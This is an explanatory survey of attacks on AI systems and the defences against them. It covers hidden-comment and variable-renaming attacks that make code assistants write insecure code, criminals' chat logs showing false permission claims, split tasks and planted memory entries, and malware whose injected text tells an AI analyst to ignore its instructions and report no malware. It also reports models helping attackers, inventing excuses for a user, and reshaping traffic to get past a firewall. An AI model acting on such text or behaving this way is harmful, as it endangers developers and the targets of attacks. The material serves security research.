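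Anthropic also added a way to catch misuse that the classifiers had let through. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude assesses each conversation just after it responds. Following a short added instruction, the model reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, of what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. This needs little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. Anthropic has used the method since June and says it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

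On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not account for misuse that both systems miss. The attacker's text is also still in the conversation when Claude makes its assessment, so text that misled the model earlier might also mislead the assessment.

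## Prompts and context that make code assistants write insecure code

A code assistant is a language model that writes or edits programs for a developer. It generates code instead of assigning inputs to categories, so an attacker has no label to change. The attacker wants a security flaw in code that otherwise works, because a developer will probably keep code that works when tested. The person who types the prompt is usually the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak that person is the attacker.

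The attacker alters the assistant's context, which is all the text the model receives along with the developer's request. Developers rarely read this text in full. The attack counts as evasion rather than poisoning because it changes only the input to a trained model. After the change, the assistant must still write working code, and any program the attacker has altered must run as before.

### How an assistant gathers context

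The simplest assistants complete code at the cursor. If $p$ is the code before the cursor and $s$ is the code after it, the model $G$ produces a completion $c$, and the finished program is $p + c + s$. Comments in $p$ affect the completion, because comments usually describe the code that follows.

Assistants also add material to the prompt that the developer did not select, such as other parts of the open file and passages from related files. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed seven major assistants and found that all of them did this automatically and none let the developer view, limit or log what it had gathered. The assistant joins the pieces into one block of text without recording who wrote each piece, so the model cannot tell a stranger's contribution from the developer's own code.

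Coding agents search the project, open files and run commands over many steps, and everything they find enters the model's context. This helps them follow the project's conventions and reuse its functions, but it also means that anyone who can change one file may be able to influence what an agent writes in another.

### How often assistants write insecure code without an attack

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 450 programming tasks made from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they removed the code around a known flaw and had the agent write a replacement from a description that never mentioned security. Some tasks required a single function and others a large part of a project. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether known attacks on it succeeded.

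The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks in only 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in 89.1% of tasks and met both conditions in 24.7%, so about 64% of its attempts worked but had a security flaw.

In one task, the agent Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functionality tests. But it failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a default setting that lets a file create any kind of object inside the program. Two other agents chose a safe setting and passed.

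The agents avoided memory errors most often, in 34% of attempts, and avoided leaking private information in fewer than 1%. Wu and colleagues explain that careful programmers check memory bounds without being told to, whereas a task description does not list which data the program should withhold.

These rates do not measure how much of all assistant-written code is insecure, because every task concerned a place where programmers had once made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured public vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tests and was one of the six tested. The model scored in the middle of the group, which suggests it gained no great advantage.

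### INSEC, a hidden comment

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called INSEC. The attacker controls the text sent from the developer's editor to the model but knows nothing about the model's internals. To show that such control was possible, the researchers built a plug-in for the editor Visual Studio Code that altered the GitHub Copilot extension. The plug-in added a comment to every completion request, on the line above the cursor, without showing it on the developer's screen.

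In one published example, a function computes the hash of a file. Without the attack, the model uses SHA-256, a strong hash function. The attacker wants it to use MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct two different files with the same hash. A harmful file can then pass for a harmless one. Both versions of the code run and return a normal-looking result, so an ordinary test would not reveal the difference.

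The attacker finds the comment by trial and error. A search program starts with a pool of candidates, changes random parts of them, requests completions for a few practice tasks and keeps the candidates that produce insecure code most often. In symbols, it looks for the comment $\sigma$ that solves

$$\max_{\sigma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(p,s)}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim G(p_\sigma,\, s)} \big[\mathbb{1}_{\text{vul}}(p + c + s)\big],$$

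where $p_\sigma$ is the code before the cursor with the comment added, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{vul}}$ is 1 if the finished program has the flaw and 0 if not. The inner average covers repeated completions of one task and the outer average covers the tasks. INSEC needs a comment that works in many programs, because the attacker computes it once and adds it to every request. The comments that the search found were mostly mixtures of words, code and unusual symbols that people could not easily interpret.

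The researchers tested five open models (StarCoder, CodeLlama and three sizes of StarCoder2), OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot as of June 2024. They covered 16 types of flaw in Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go and C/C++, and computed a separate comment for each type. They measured the final results on tasks the search had not used, with 100 completions per task.

On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the share of insecure completions rose from 22% to about 73%. It also rose by around 50 percentage points on the other systems. Jenko and colleagues added the same comments to standard programming exercises to measure the effect on ordinary work. The weaker models lost up to 22% of their correct answers, but GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot lost almost none. The researchers suggest that capable models can ignore the comment when it is irrelevant to the task, which would make the attack harder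 to notice on better assistants.

The search cost at most $5.80 for each type of flaw on OpenAI's model. An attacker could avoid querying that model, since comments computed on StarCoder and CodeLlama raised its rate of insecure code to 55% and 59%, respectively. Comments for four types of flaw also worked well when combined in one request.

One weakness of the threat model is that a plug-in that can rewrite another extension can already run commands on the developer's computer, so the attacker hardly needs Copilot to do damage there. But INSEC also lets the attacker introduce a flaw into the developer's product, one that looks like an ordinary mistake and remains after someone removes the plug-in. The researchers notified the models' makers 45 days before publication and withheld the comments they had found.

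### XOXO, renamed variables

In XOXO, short for cross-origin context poisoning, an attacker renames variables or functions in a shared project's existing code. The attacker needs only permission to contribute to the project and does not poison any training data. Renaming every occurrence of a variable or function doesn't change how the program behaves. But a language model predicts code from the words around it, so the new names can change what it writes.

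In the researchers' demonstration, the attacker shortened the name of one variable in a web application. A second developer then had Copilot write a search feature in the same file. Copilot had kept the visitor's search text separate from the database command when the variable had its original name, but after the renaming it inserted the text directly into the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, let a visitor take control of the query. The attack also worked when the variable was in another file. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub and believe the company has since fixed this specific attack.

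To find effective renamings automatically, Štorek and colleagues used the model's confidence, which they define as the average log-probability of the $n$ tokens in its answer:

$$\alpha(C) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}.$$

Here $C$ is the code in the prompt, and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave to the $k$th token of the answer. Correct answers tend to have high confidence, so a renaming that lowers confidence may be a step towards a mistake. The researchers found that two such renamings, $g_i$ and $g_j$, usually lower it further when combined:

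$$\alpha\big(g_i \cdot g_j(C)\big) \le \min\big(\alpha(g_i(C)),\, \alpha(g_j(C))\big).$$

This is a statistical tendency, but it greatly shortens the search. Twenty possible renamings, each applied or not, give more than a million combinations. The search first tries renamings one at a time. If none causes an error, it combines them step by step, starting with those that lowered confidence most.

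The researchers tested eight models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and six open models. Each prompt contained a problem to solve and three randomly chosen solved problems. The attacker could change names in the solved problems. The researchers used two sets of simple Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to test whether the attack could cause any bug, and a third set, CWEval, to test whether it could cause a security flaw in code that still worked. The table gives results for four of the models, counting only problems that each model had solved correctly before the attack.

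| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Security flaws, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% |

The paper's average success rate of 73.2% gives equal weight to the three sets of problems, two of which involve ordinary bugs. The average was 83.7% for bugs and 52.3% for security flaws. Security flaws typically took 3,000 to 6,000 queries per attack, while most bugs took a few hundred at most. The search on Claude was unguided because its maker does not reveal the model's probabilities. It still produced results, so the probabilities helped the search but were not essential.

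In the security cases the researchers examined closely, the models left something out. GPT-4.1, for example, stopped checking user-supplied text before placing it in a web response header. A missing check is easy to overlook because nothing in the remaining code is wrong.

A real attacker would have to predict what the victim will request, reproduce the victim's assistant and context, and find a renaming that still works if the context changes. The Copilot demonstration shows that this is possible in one planned case. The experiments do not measure how often the attack would succeed when the attacker has to guess the developer's request.

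### Altered prompts and secure-code methods

Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, ran 2,800 trials with simpler manipulations. They added direct instructions to use an insecure technique, hints such as saying the code was only a quick prototype, or examples of insecure code. The average rate of vulnerable code rose from 3.5% with neutral prompts to 37.4%. They tested versions of CodeT5+, CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 available in December 2024, which were already old when the study appeared.

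The averages count each model equally, although CodeT5+ and CodeLlama had 1,000 trials each and GPT-4 had only 300. Weighted by trials, the rise is from about 5% to 31%. Much of the rise came from direct instructions, which succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 80% on GPT-4. Hints and examples each succeeded only 10% of the time on GPT-4. With direct instructions, the model is following a plain request for insecure code, which a developer who read the text could notice. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. GPT-4's three rates average 33%, but the paper reports 40% for the same trials.

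Text placed just before the code to be written succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 23% for text more than 300 tokens away. The comment used in INSEC also worked best on the line above the cursor.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three methods for making models write secure code by default. Sven adds a learned prefix to each prompt, SafeCoder trains the model further on security examples, and PromSec scans and repairs the code and rewrites the prompt until the scanner finds no flaws. The researchers then altered the prompts, for instance by rewording comments as a beginner's questions, reversing security advice or adding code that never runs. With the altered prompts, only 3% to 17% of the programs were both secure and functional.

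The attacks only partly explain the low rates. The methods also ran on old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for PromSec, and a program had to pass several scanners, a check by a language model and a set of tests. The paper's finding about measurement is likely to hold for longer than these rates. Code scanners alone overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21. A method can remove every warning by deleting code that the developer needed, and 37% to 60% of the programs that counted as secure did not work.

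### Whether the results hold for current agents

Jenko and colleagues left coding agents to future work, and Štorek and colleagues tested single Python functions. The specific comments and renamings these studies found may well fail on an agent that reads dozens of files and runs its own tests. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that context still affects security, from tests of current agents without an attacker.

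The researchers made 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent had to write the same missing code, at a place that had once contained a memory error. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers then built each finished project and ran it on an input known to trigger the original error.

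All five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often in the version with insecure examples than in the one with secure examples. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. There was no neutral version, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of secure examples. A separate experiment, in which agents wrote web applications alongside unrelated ones, did include a neutral version. Compared with that version, unrelated insecure applications lowered the rate of secure, working code by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

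An instruction to follow the project's style widened the C and C++ gap to between 39 and 55 points. Štorek and colleagues included a similar instruction in their prompts, so XOXO may be less effective against an assistant whose prompts don't include one.

Sun and colleagues excluded deliberately planted code but wrote that it would exploit the same mechanism. An attacker who planted code would have to get visibly insecure code into the project, which is riskier than renaming a variable. But many projects already contain insecure code that nobody planted, and each copy an agent makes becomes another example for the next agent.

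### Defences

The simplest defence is to ask for secure code. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence doing so to every task, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure, working code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its overall rate of working code hardly changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of secure, working code rose by only 1.1 percentage points. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure code with a similar reminder was 100% when the examples were secure but only 68% when they were insecure. Against the INSEC attack, a comment requesting secure code reduced the rate of insecure completions only from 76% to 62%, even though the attacker had not adapted to it.

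Context filters, like guardrail classifiers, must trade catching attacks against rejecting ordinary requests. Jenko and colleagues tried rejecting requests that contained improbable text. A threshold that caught 89% of attacked requests also rejected so many ordinary ones that the assistant gave fewer than 30% of its usual correct answers. When they set the threshold so that no ordinary requests were rejected, the filter caught no attacks. Deleting all comments stops INSEC, but it reduced the models' correct answers by about a tenth. Banning unusual symbols did not weaken the attack, because the search found equally effective comments in plain characters.

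Del Orbe and colleagues report better results for a detector that checks both the prompt and the finished code. It caught 89.1% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. But 0.3% of the test's 560 trials is fewer than two, so the true rate could be several times higher. The detector also looked for the kinds of phrases the researchers themselves had used. None of these checks would catch XOXO, whose renamed code contains no instructions or suspicious phrases.

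An assistant could instead limit where its context comes from, but excluding other people's code altogether would remove the material that makes the assistant's code fit the project. Štorek and colleagues recommend logging the source of each piece of context, so that a developer who finds a flaw can trace it to a contribution. Logging does not prevent the attack. Processing trusted and untrusted code separately might, but the researchers think this would first require a much better understanding of how models work. They also tried training models on altered code, and the attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time.

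Scanning the finished code can find a flaw regardless of how it got there. A scanner can easily flag a call to a known insecure function such as MD5, but a missing security check is much harder to detect. In a manual check by Jenko and colleagues, 98% of the flaws their scanner reported were real. However, they knew which flaw to look for in each task and chose the scanner's rules accordingly, whereas a company scanning its own code has to look for every kind of flaw at once.

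Sun and colleagues had three agents look for bugs in insecure code the agents had just written, and they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The test included only insecure code, so it did not measure the false-positive rate. Repair is harder than detection. In *SecProbe* (2026), which gave agents 353 tasks in vulnerable projects, no agent fully repaired more than 30%.

Human reviewers have two chances to stop an attack like XOXO. They can reject the attacker's contribution, though a renaming gives them no security reason to, or they can notice the flaw in the code the assistant writes. Assistants rarely warn them about it. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a possible flaw in its closing message for 11.8% of its insecure programs, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Reviewers therefore have to read the code itself and consider which checks are missing, but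 Sun and colleagues say developers review a shrinking share of what agents write.

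## What attackers outside the laboratory do

Researchers, contestants and paid testers carried out most of the attacks described so far. Criminals rarely publish their methods, so the evidence comes mainly from what they leave behind, such as phishing pages, chat logs on exposed servers and malware uploaded for scanning. Most of this evidence shows simple tricks, but each source would miss some kinds of attacker.

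### Research on products in use

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) surveys cases that others had called "real-world", most of them from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. One of the paper's categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes on production systems. These show that an attack is possible, but not who would want to carry it out or how great the risk is.

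Researchers were also behind the Proofpoint case, CVE-2019-20634. They used the scores in the email headers to build a copy of the filter, much as Biggio and colleagues had built a substitute for a PDF detector. The catalogue entry describes what an attacker could do with the scores but does not report a criminal campaign.

### Phishing pages that a commercial detector was unsure about

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for criminal cases. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI incidents, and found no incidents that resulted from adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector it had deployed. The detector used deep learning to judge whether a web page looked like the site of a well-known brand.

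In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a detector of this kind at a company they call Sigma. The detector computes its confidence that a page is imitating a brand. It labels the page phishing if that confidence is high and harmless if it is low. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts, because blocking them all would cause too many false positives.

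In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

Anyone with an image editor could make the changes on these pages, which mostly affected the brand's name or logo. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the ATLAS entry on the case, lists the number of pages with each change. The most common were a different style for the brand's name (25), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name (16) or the logo (13), stretched the logo (11) or put a pattern behind it (8). The counts, including those not listed here, add up to 147, so some pages must have combined several changes. Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques had been known for decades. The pages got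 past the model that compares appearances, but other parts of the company's system identified them.

The way the company collected the pages limits what can be learned from them. Suppose a detector labels a page phishing above a confidence of 0.9 and harmless below 0.5, and sends anything in between to a queue for analysts. A blurred logo that lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.7 puts the page in the queue, while a carefully computed change that lowers it to 0.3 keeps the page out. A sample from the queue would therefore include partial successes but miss the most effective attacks.

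The pages also do not show what their makers intended. A phisher might have blurred a logo to mislead a detector, or might have copied a poor image. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of this detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. Some of the 100 pages may therefore have evaded the detector without being designed to.

A phishing page also has to deceive people, and the crude changes seem to make it worse at this. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), participants recognised a sample of the 100 pages as phishing more often than they did ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also made four kinds of altered page, all of which evaded a detector they had trained. Added spelling mistakes made people more suspicious, but the other three changes, such as a new background image, deceived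 people about as often as unaltered phishing did, so a phisher could use them to evade that detector without losing victims.

Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual, whereas Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants. Most of the evasive pages that the latter team received from Sigma were poorly made, and participants easily spotted some of these, but a few well-made ones deceived almost everyone, including people who worked in IT.

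### Recovered chat logs

Chat logs show attackers' methods more fully because they record failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, analysed logs from people who had used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini for hacking and fraud. Such tools save the user's prompts on the computer where they run, and the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

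Talos found that most of the time the user claimed to have permission, for example by saying that they owned the target or that the work was part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty programme, and the model complied without asking for proof. It found no sophisticated encoding or other technical tricks of the kind that researchers test against guardrail classifiers. One user described the work as a contest, but the targets were live services, including surveillance cameras. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for this user in two long sessions.

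In another case, the operator of a bulk email system wanted to send "account update" messages to old address lists. The model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but reversed its judgement when the operator claimed to have once run the service that the addresses came from. It also gave an innocent explanation for the lists' names that the operator had not offered and that was inconsistent with other parts of the logs.

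One user saved a statement in the assistant's memory that all targets were approved, so that it applied to every later session. Others divided a harmful job into parts. The makers of Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit, split each operation among more than a dozen AI agents and described the tasks in neutral language. No agent had the whole plan, and Talos found little or no sign that the models refused. The toolkit's operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in South-East Asia. Splitting a job into harmless-looking parts exploits the same weakness that led Anthropic to replace its separate input and output classifiers, although an exchange classifier would not necessarily connect tasks given to different agents.

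The models refused some requests, but often with little effect. One refused to continue work on a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had written a basic version. When another refused to look for flaws in an app, the user switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. An attacker who can switch models does not need to evade the guardrail. In other logs, the model asked for written authorisation and would not continue without it.

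A false claim of permission is harder to judge than most of the attacks covered so far. An altered stop sign is still a stop sign, so a classifier that reads it as something else is plainly wrong. But a request to test a website for flaws can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the site, and the classifier can't establish that from the prompt. One set of logs apparently came from a genuine researcher in a private bug bounty programme, whose instructions to the model listed the permitted targets. Even a classifier that no disguise could fool would still have trouble telling this researcher from someone who made up a similar list. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do such work for a living.

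The logs come only from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may use better techniques. Talos reports that simple claims usually worked, but it gives no total for requests or refusals, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. It also does not distinguish the models' trained refusals from blocks by any guardrail classifiers around them. Some logs were incomplete. For one credential thief, Talos recovered the instruction files and the finished tools but no conversations. In several cases involving security testing, it could not tell whether the user had a client's permission or had made that up to persuade the model.

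Other evidence partly supports the finding. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, by the Google threat analyst Larsen, also reports attackers posing as students in a hacking contest. Google runs the Gemini models, so its evidence does not depend on attackers leaving their files exposed. But some attackers evidently work harder on their prompts than most of those in Talos's logs. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes jailbreak attempts and repeated reworking of prompts in logs from a campaign that took about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies.

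### Malware with a message for an AI analyst

Security analysts increasingly use language models to explain what a suspicious program does. A program's author can therefore try to influence the verdict by putting instructions for the model in the program, a technique called prompt injection. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware that contained a prompt injection. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded the malware to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The injected text told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware.

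Like the game text in the Cylance bypass, the message only had to change the model's verdict and did not need to do anything when the program ran. It failed on both models that Check Point tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued with their original task.

Check Point thought the file was a prototype or an isolated component because it seemed half-finished. It set up resources that it never used, and it collected private files from the victim's computer but printed their contents on the screen instead of sending them to the attacker. The researchers had only the file to examine, so they had to guess whether its author meant the message as a serious attempt, an experiment or a joke. They also had no evidence of how other models or commercial scanners would respond to it.

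The sample therefore shows that at least one malware author had thought of the attack, but not that it works. Check Point expected more and better attempts, as happened with sandboxes, which malware authors have developed hundreds of ways to detect or escape. This sample also contained several checks for sandboxes, which were much more developed than its message to the model.

### Whether evasion of network detectors is practical

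The argument that sophisticated evasion is impractical is strongest for network-intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for signs of an attack. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) describe what an attacker would need in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. A white-box attack requires the model's internals, which an outsider does not have. A query-based attack requires the detector's outputs, but the detector sends its alerts to the network's managers, so the attacker does not learn the score or even the final label.

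That leaves the attacker two options. One is to train a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers to the real detector, but this requires traffic similar to the real detector's training data. The other is to change the traffic blindly, which gives inconsistent results.

The attacker also has to produce real traffic with the chosen features, and those features depend on one another. If a connection has ten packets of 100 bytes each, and the attacker enlarges one to 1,000 bytes to change the largest packet size, the average size rises from 100 to 190 bytes and the total from 1,000 to 1,900. Such side effects, which Pierazzi and colleagues described for programs, may make the traffic look more suspicious.

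Regular retraining can also make evasion harder, because the attacker may have prepared the attack for an older version of the model. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, continuous retraining made gradient-based attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data. They do not claim that it stops such attacks completely.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees that gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical, but considers simple blind changes more practical because they require no knowledge of the model or access to its outputs. Defenders should therefore not expect the attacks that researchers study most, but their detectors may still be vulnerable to simpler ones.

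The argument also depends on the attacker getting no feedback. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep those that work best. This is hard against a detector that reports only to its owner, but much easier against antivirus software, which an attacker can install and test in private, or a chatbot, which visibly refuses. In a small example from Talos's logs, a web firewall revealed its decision by blocking a user's testing tool, and the AI assistant that had written the tool then altered the tool's requests to look like ordinary traffic from WordPress, a common website system.

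### Why successful evasion leaves few records

The lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it seems. An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported, and a successful evasion raises no alarm. Even if defenders later find the altered file, they may record it as an ordinary miss. They also can't tell from text added to malware whether the attacker computed gradients, tried a hundred variations or guessed. Similarly, Cisco Talos' *Spy vs. spy* says that most of the benefits attackers get from generative AI are impossible to detect in the finished malware.

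Apruzzese and colleagues accept this objection. They write that attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples. The objection explains why evidence might be missing, but it does not show that sophisticated attacks are happening.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue, without relying on the records, that attackers choose the method that achieves their goal with the least money and effort. If blurring a logo is enough, they have no reason to compute anything. Researchers usually measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In the 2021 phishing contest, for example, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three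 gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

Real systems can make sophisticated attacks even harder. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, the first of which were meant to block large-scale activity such as repeated queries. The system delayed its responses, so a spammer might not know which action had triggered one or whether machine learning was involved. Few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. An attack that fools the deep-learning model in the laboratory would first have to get past the earlier layers.

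The cost argument supports the view that simple evasion was the norm in 2022, when the researchers collected the phishing pages, but it is a less reliable guide to later years because costs change. According to a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce on their poster, the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that can generate varied attacks without an obvious signature, not the optimisation. Talos's logs record that by 2026 people with limited programming skills were having AI assistants build and repair their tools, although the novices among them still struggled to get much out of the results.

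## General defences and how they are tested

Most of the fixes described so far addressed a single attack. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, and Anthropic trained a classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report. Researchers have also looked for general defences meant to withstand every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has tried yet. Many of these defences looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

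### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss $J$ low on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's problem of finding, with the weights fixed, the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The defender's problem is the minimum outside the brackets, where the weights are adjusted to keep the loss low even in this worst case.

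Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack. The usual choice, projected gradient descent, repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the clipping function keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. After several steps, the training program updates the weights using the altered image and its correct label. It then uses the new weights to attack the next images.

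An invented example shows why adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose one set of weights has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 4.0 on the worst altered ones, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would produce the first set and adversarial training the second, although the second does worse on unaltered images.

With a ten-step attack, the method also takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training, because each step needs a pass through the network before the pass that updates the weights. Some versions reduce this by using fewer steps or reusing calculations.

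### What RobustBench measures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended image classifiers under a standard test, AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, the limit is 4.

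The table combines the *RobustBench* leaderboard with the model tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish alongside it. The figures date from spring 2026.

| Dataset and limit | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
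| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Adversarial training works within its limit, since the undefended models classify none of the attacked images correctly. But the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of them, even though the test has only ten categories.

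The best defended ImageNet model is more accurate on unaltered images than the undefended ResNet-50 because it uses a larger and newer design. The two ResNet-50 rows share a design, and there adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 12.5 percentage points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares nearly all of its 186 defended models from the leaderboard with undefended models of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because over half the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related design instead of the same one.

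Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling changes that nobody planned. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary classifier got 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images right in heavy simulated fog, but three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but a carmaker would have to check fog separately.

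Most of the progress since 2018 has come from larger networks and more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how robust accuracy grows with model size and training data, and set the current CIFAR-10 record. Its record model was trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. The paper also found that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computing, beat it by about one point.

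The fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, and even approaching that would take an impractical amount of computing. People also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining error is therefore a fault in the test. The record has stood since 2024, and Bunzel notes that the leaderboard has no models newer than that.

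### Randomized smoothing

A RobustBench score shows only that certain attacks failed. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack within a stated distance of the original input, including attacks not yet invented. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version of this guarantee in 2019.

The method makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation smaller than

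$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the output. $R$ is a Euclidean distance, found by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Take noise of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so

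$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

The guarantee holds because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Moving the input by a distance $r$ can lower the leading label's value on the normal curve by at most $r/\sigma$. A move of 1.16 can therefore lower it by up to 2.33 standard deviations, which would take the leading label from 99% to 50% and could bring the runner-up level with it. After any smaller move, the leading label stays ahead.

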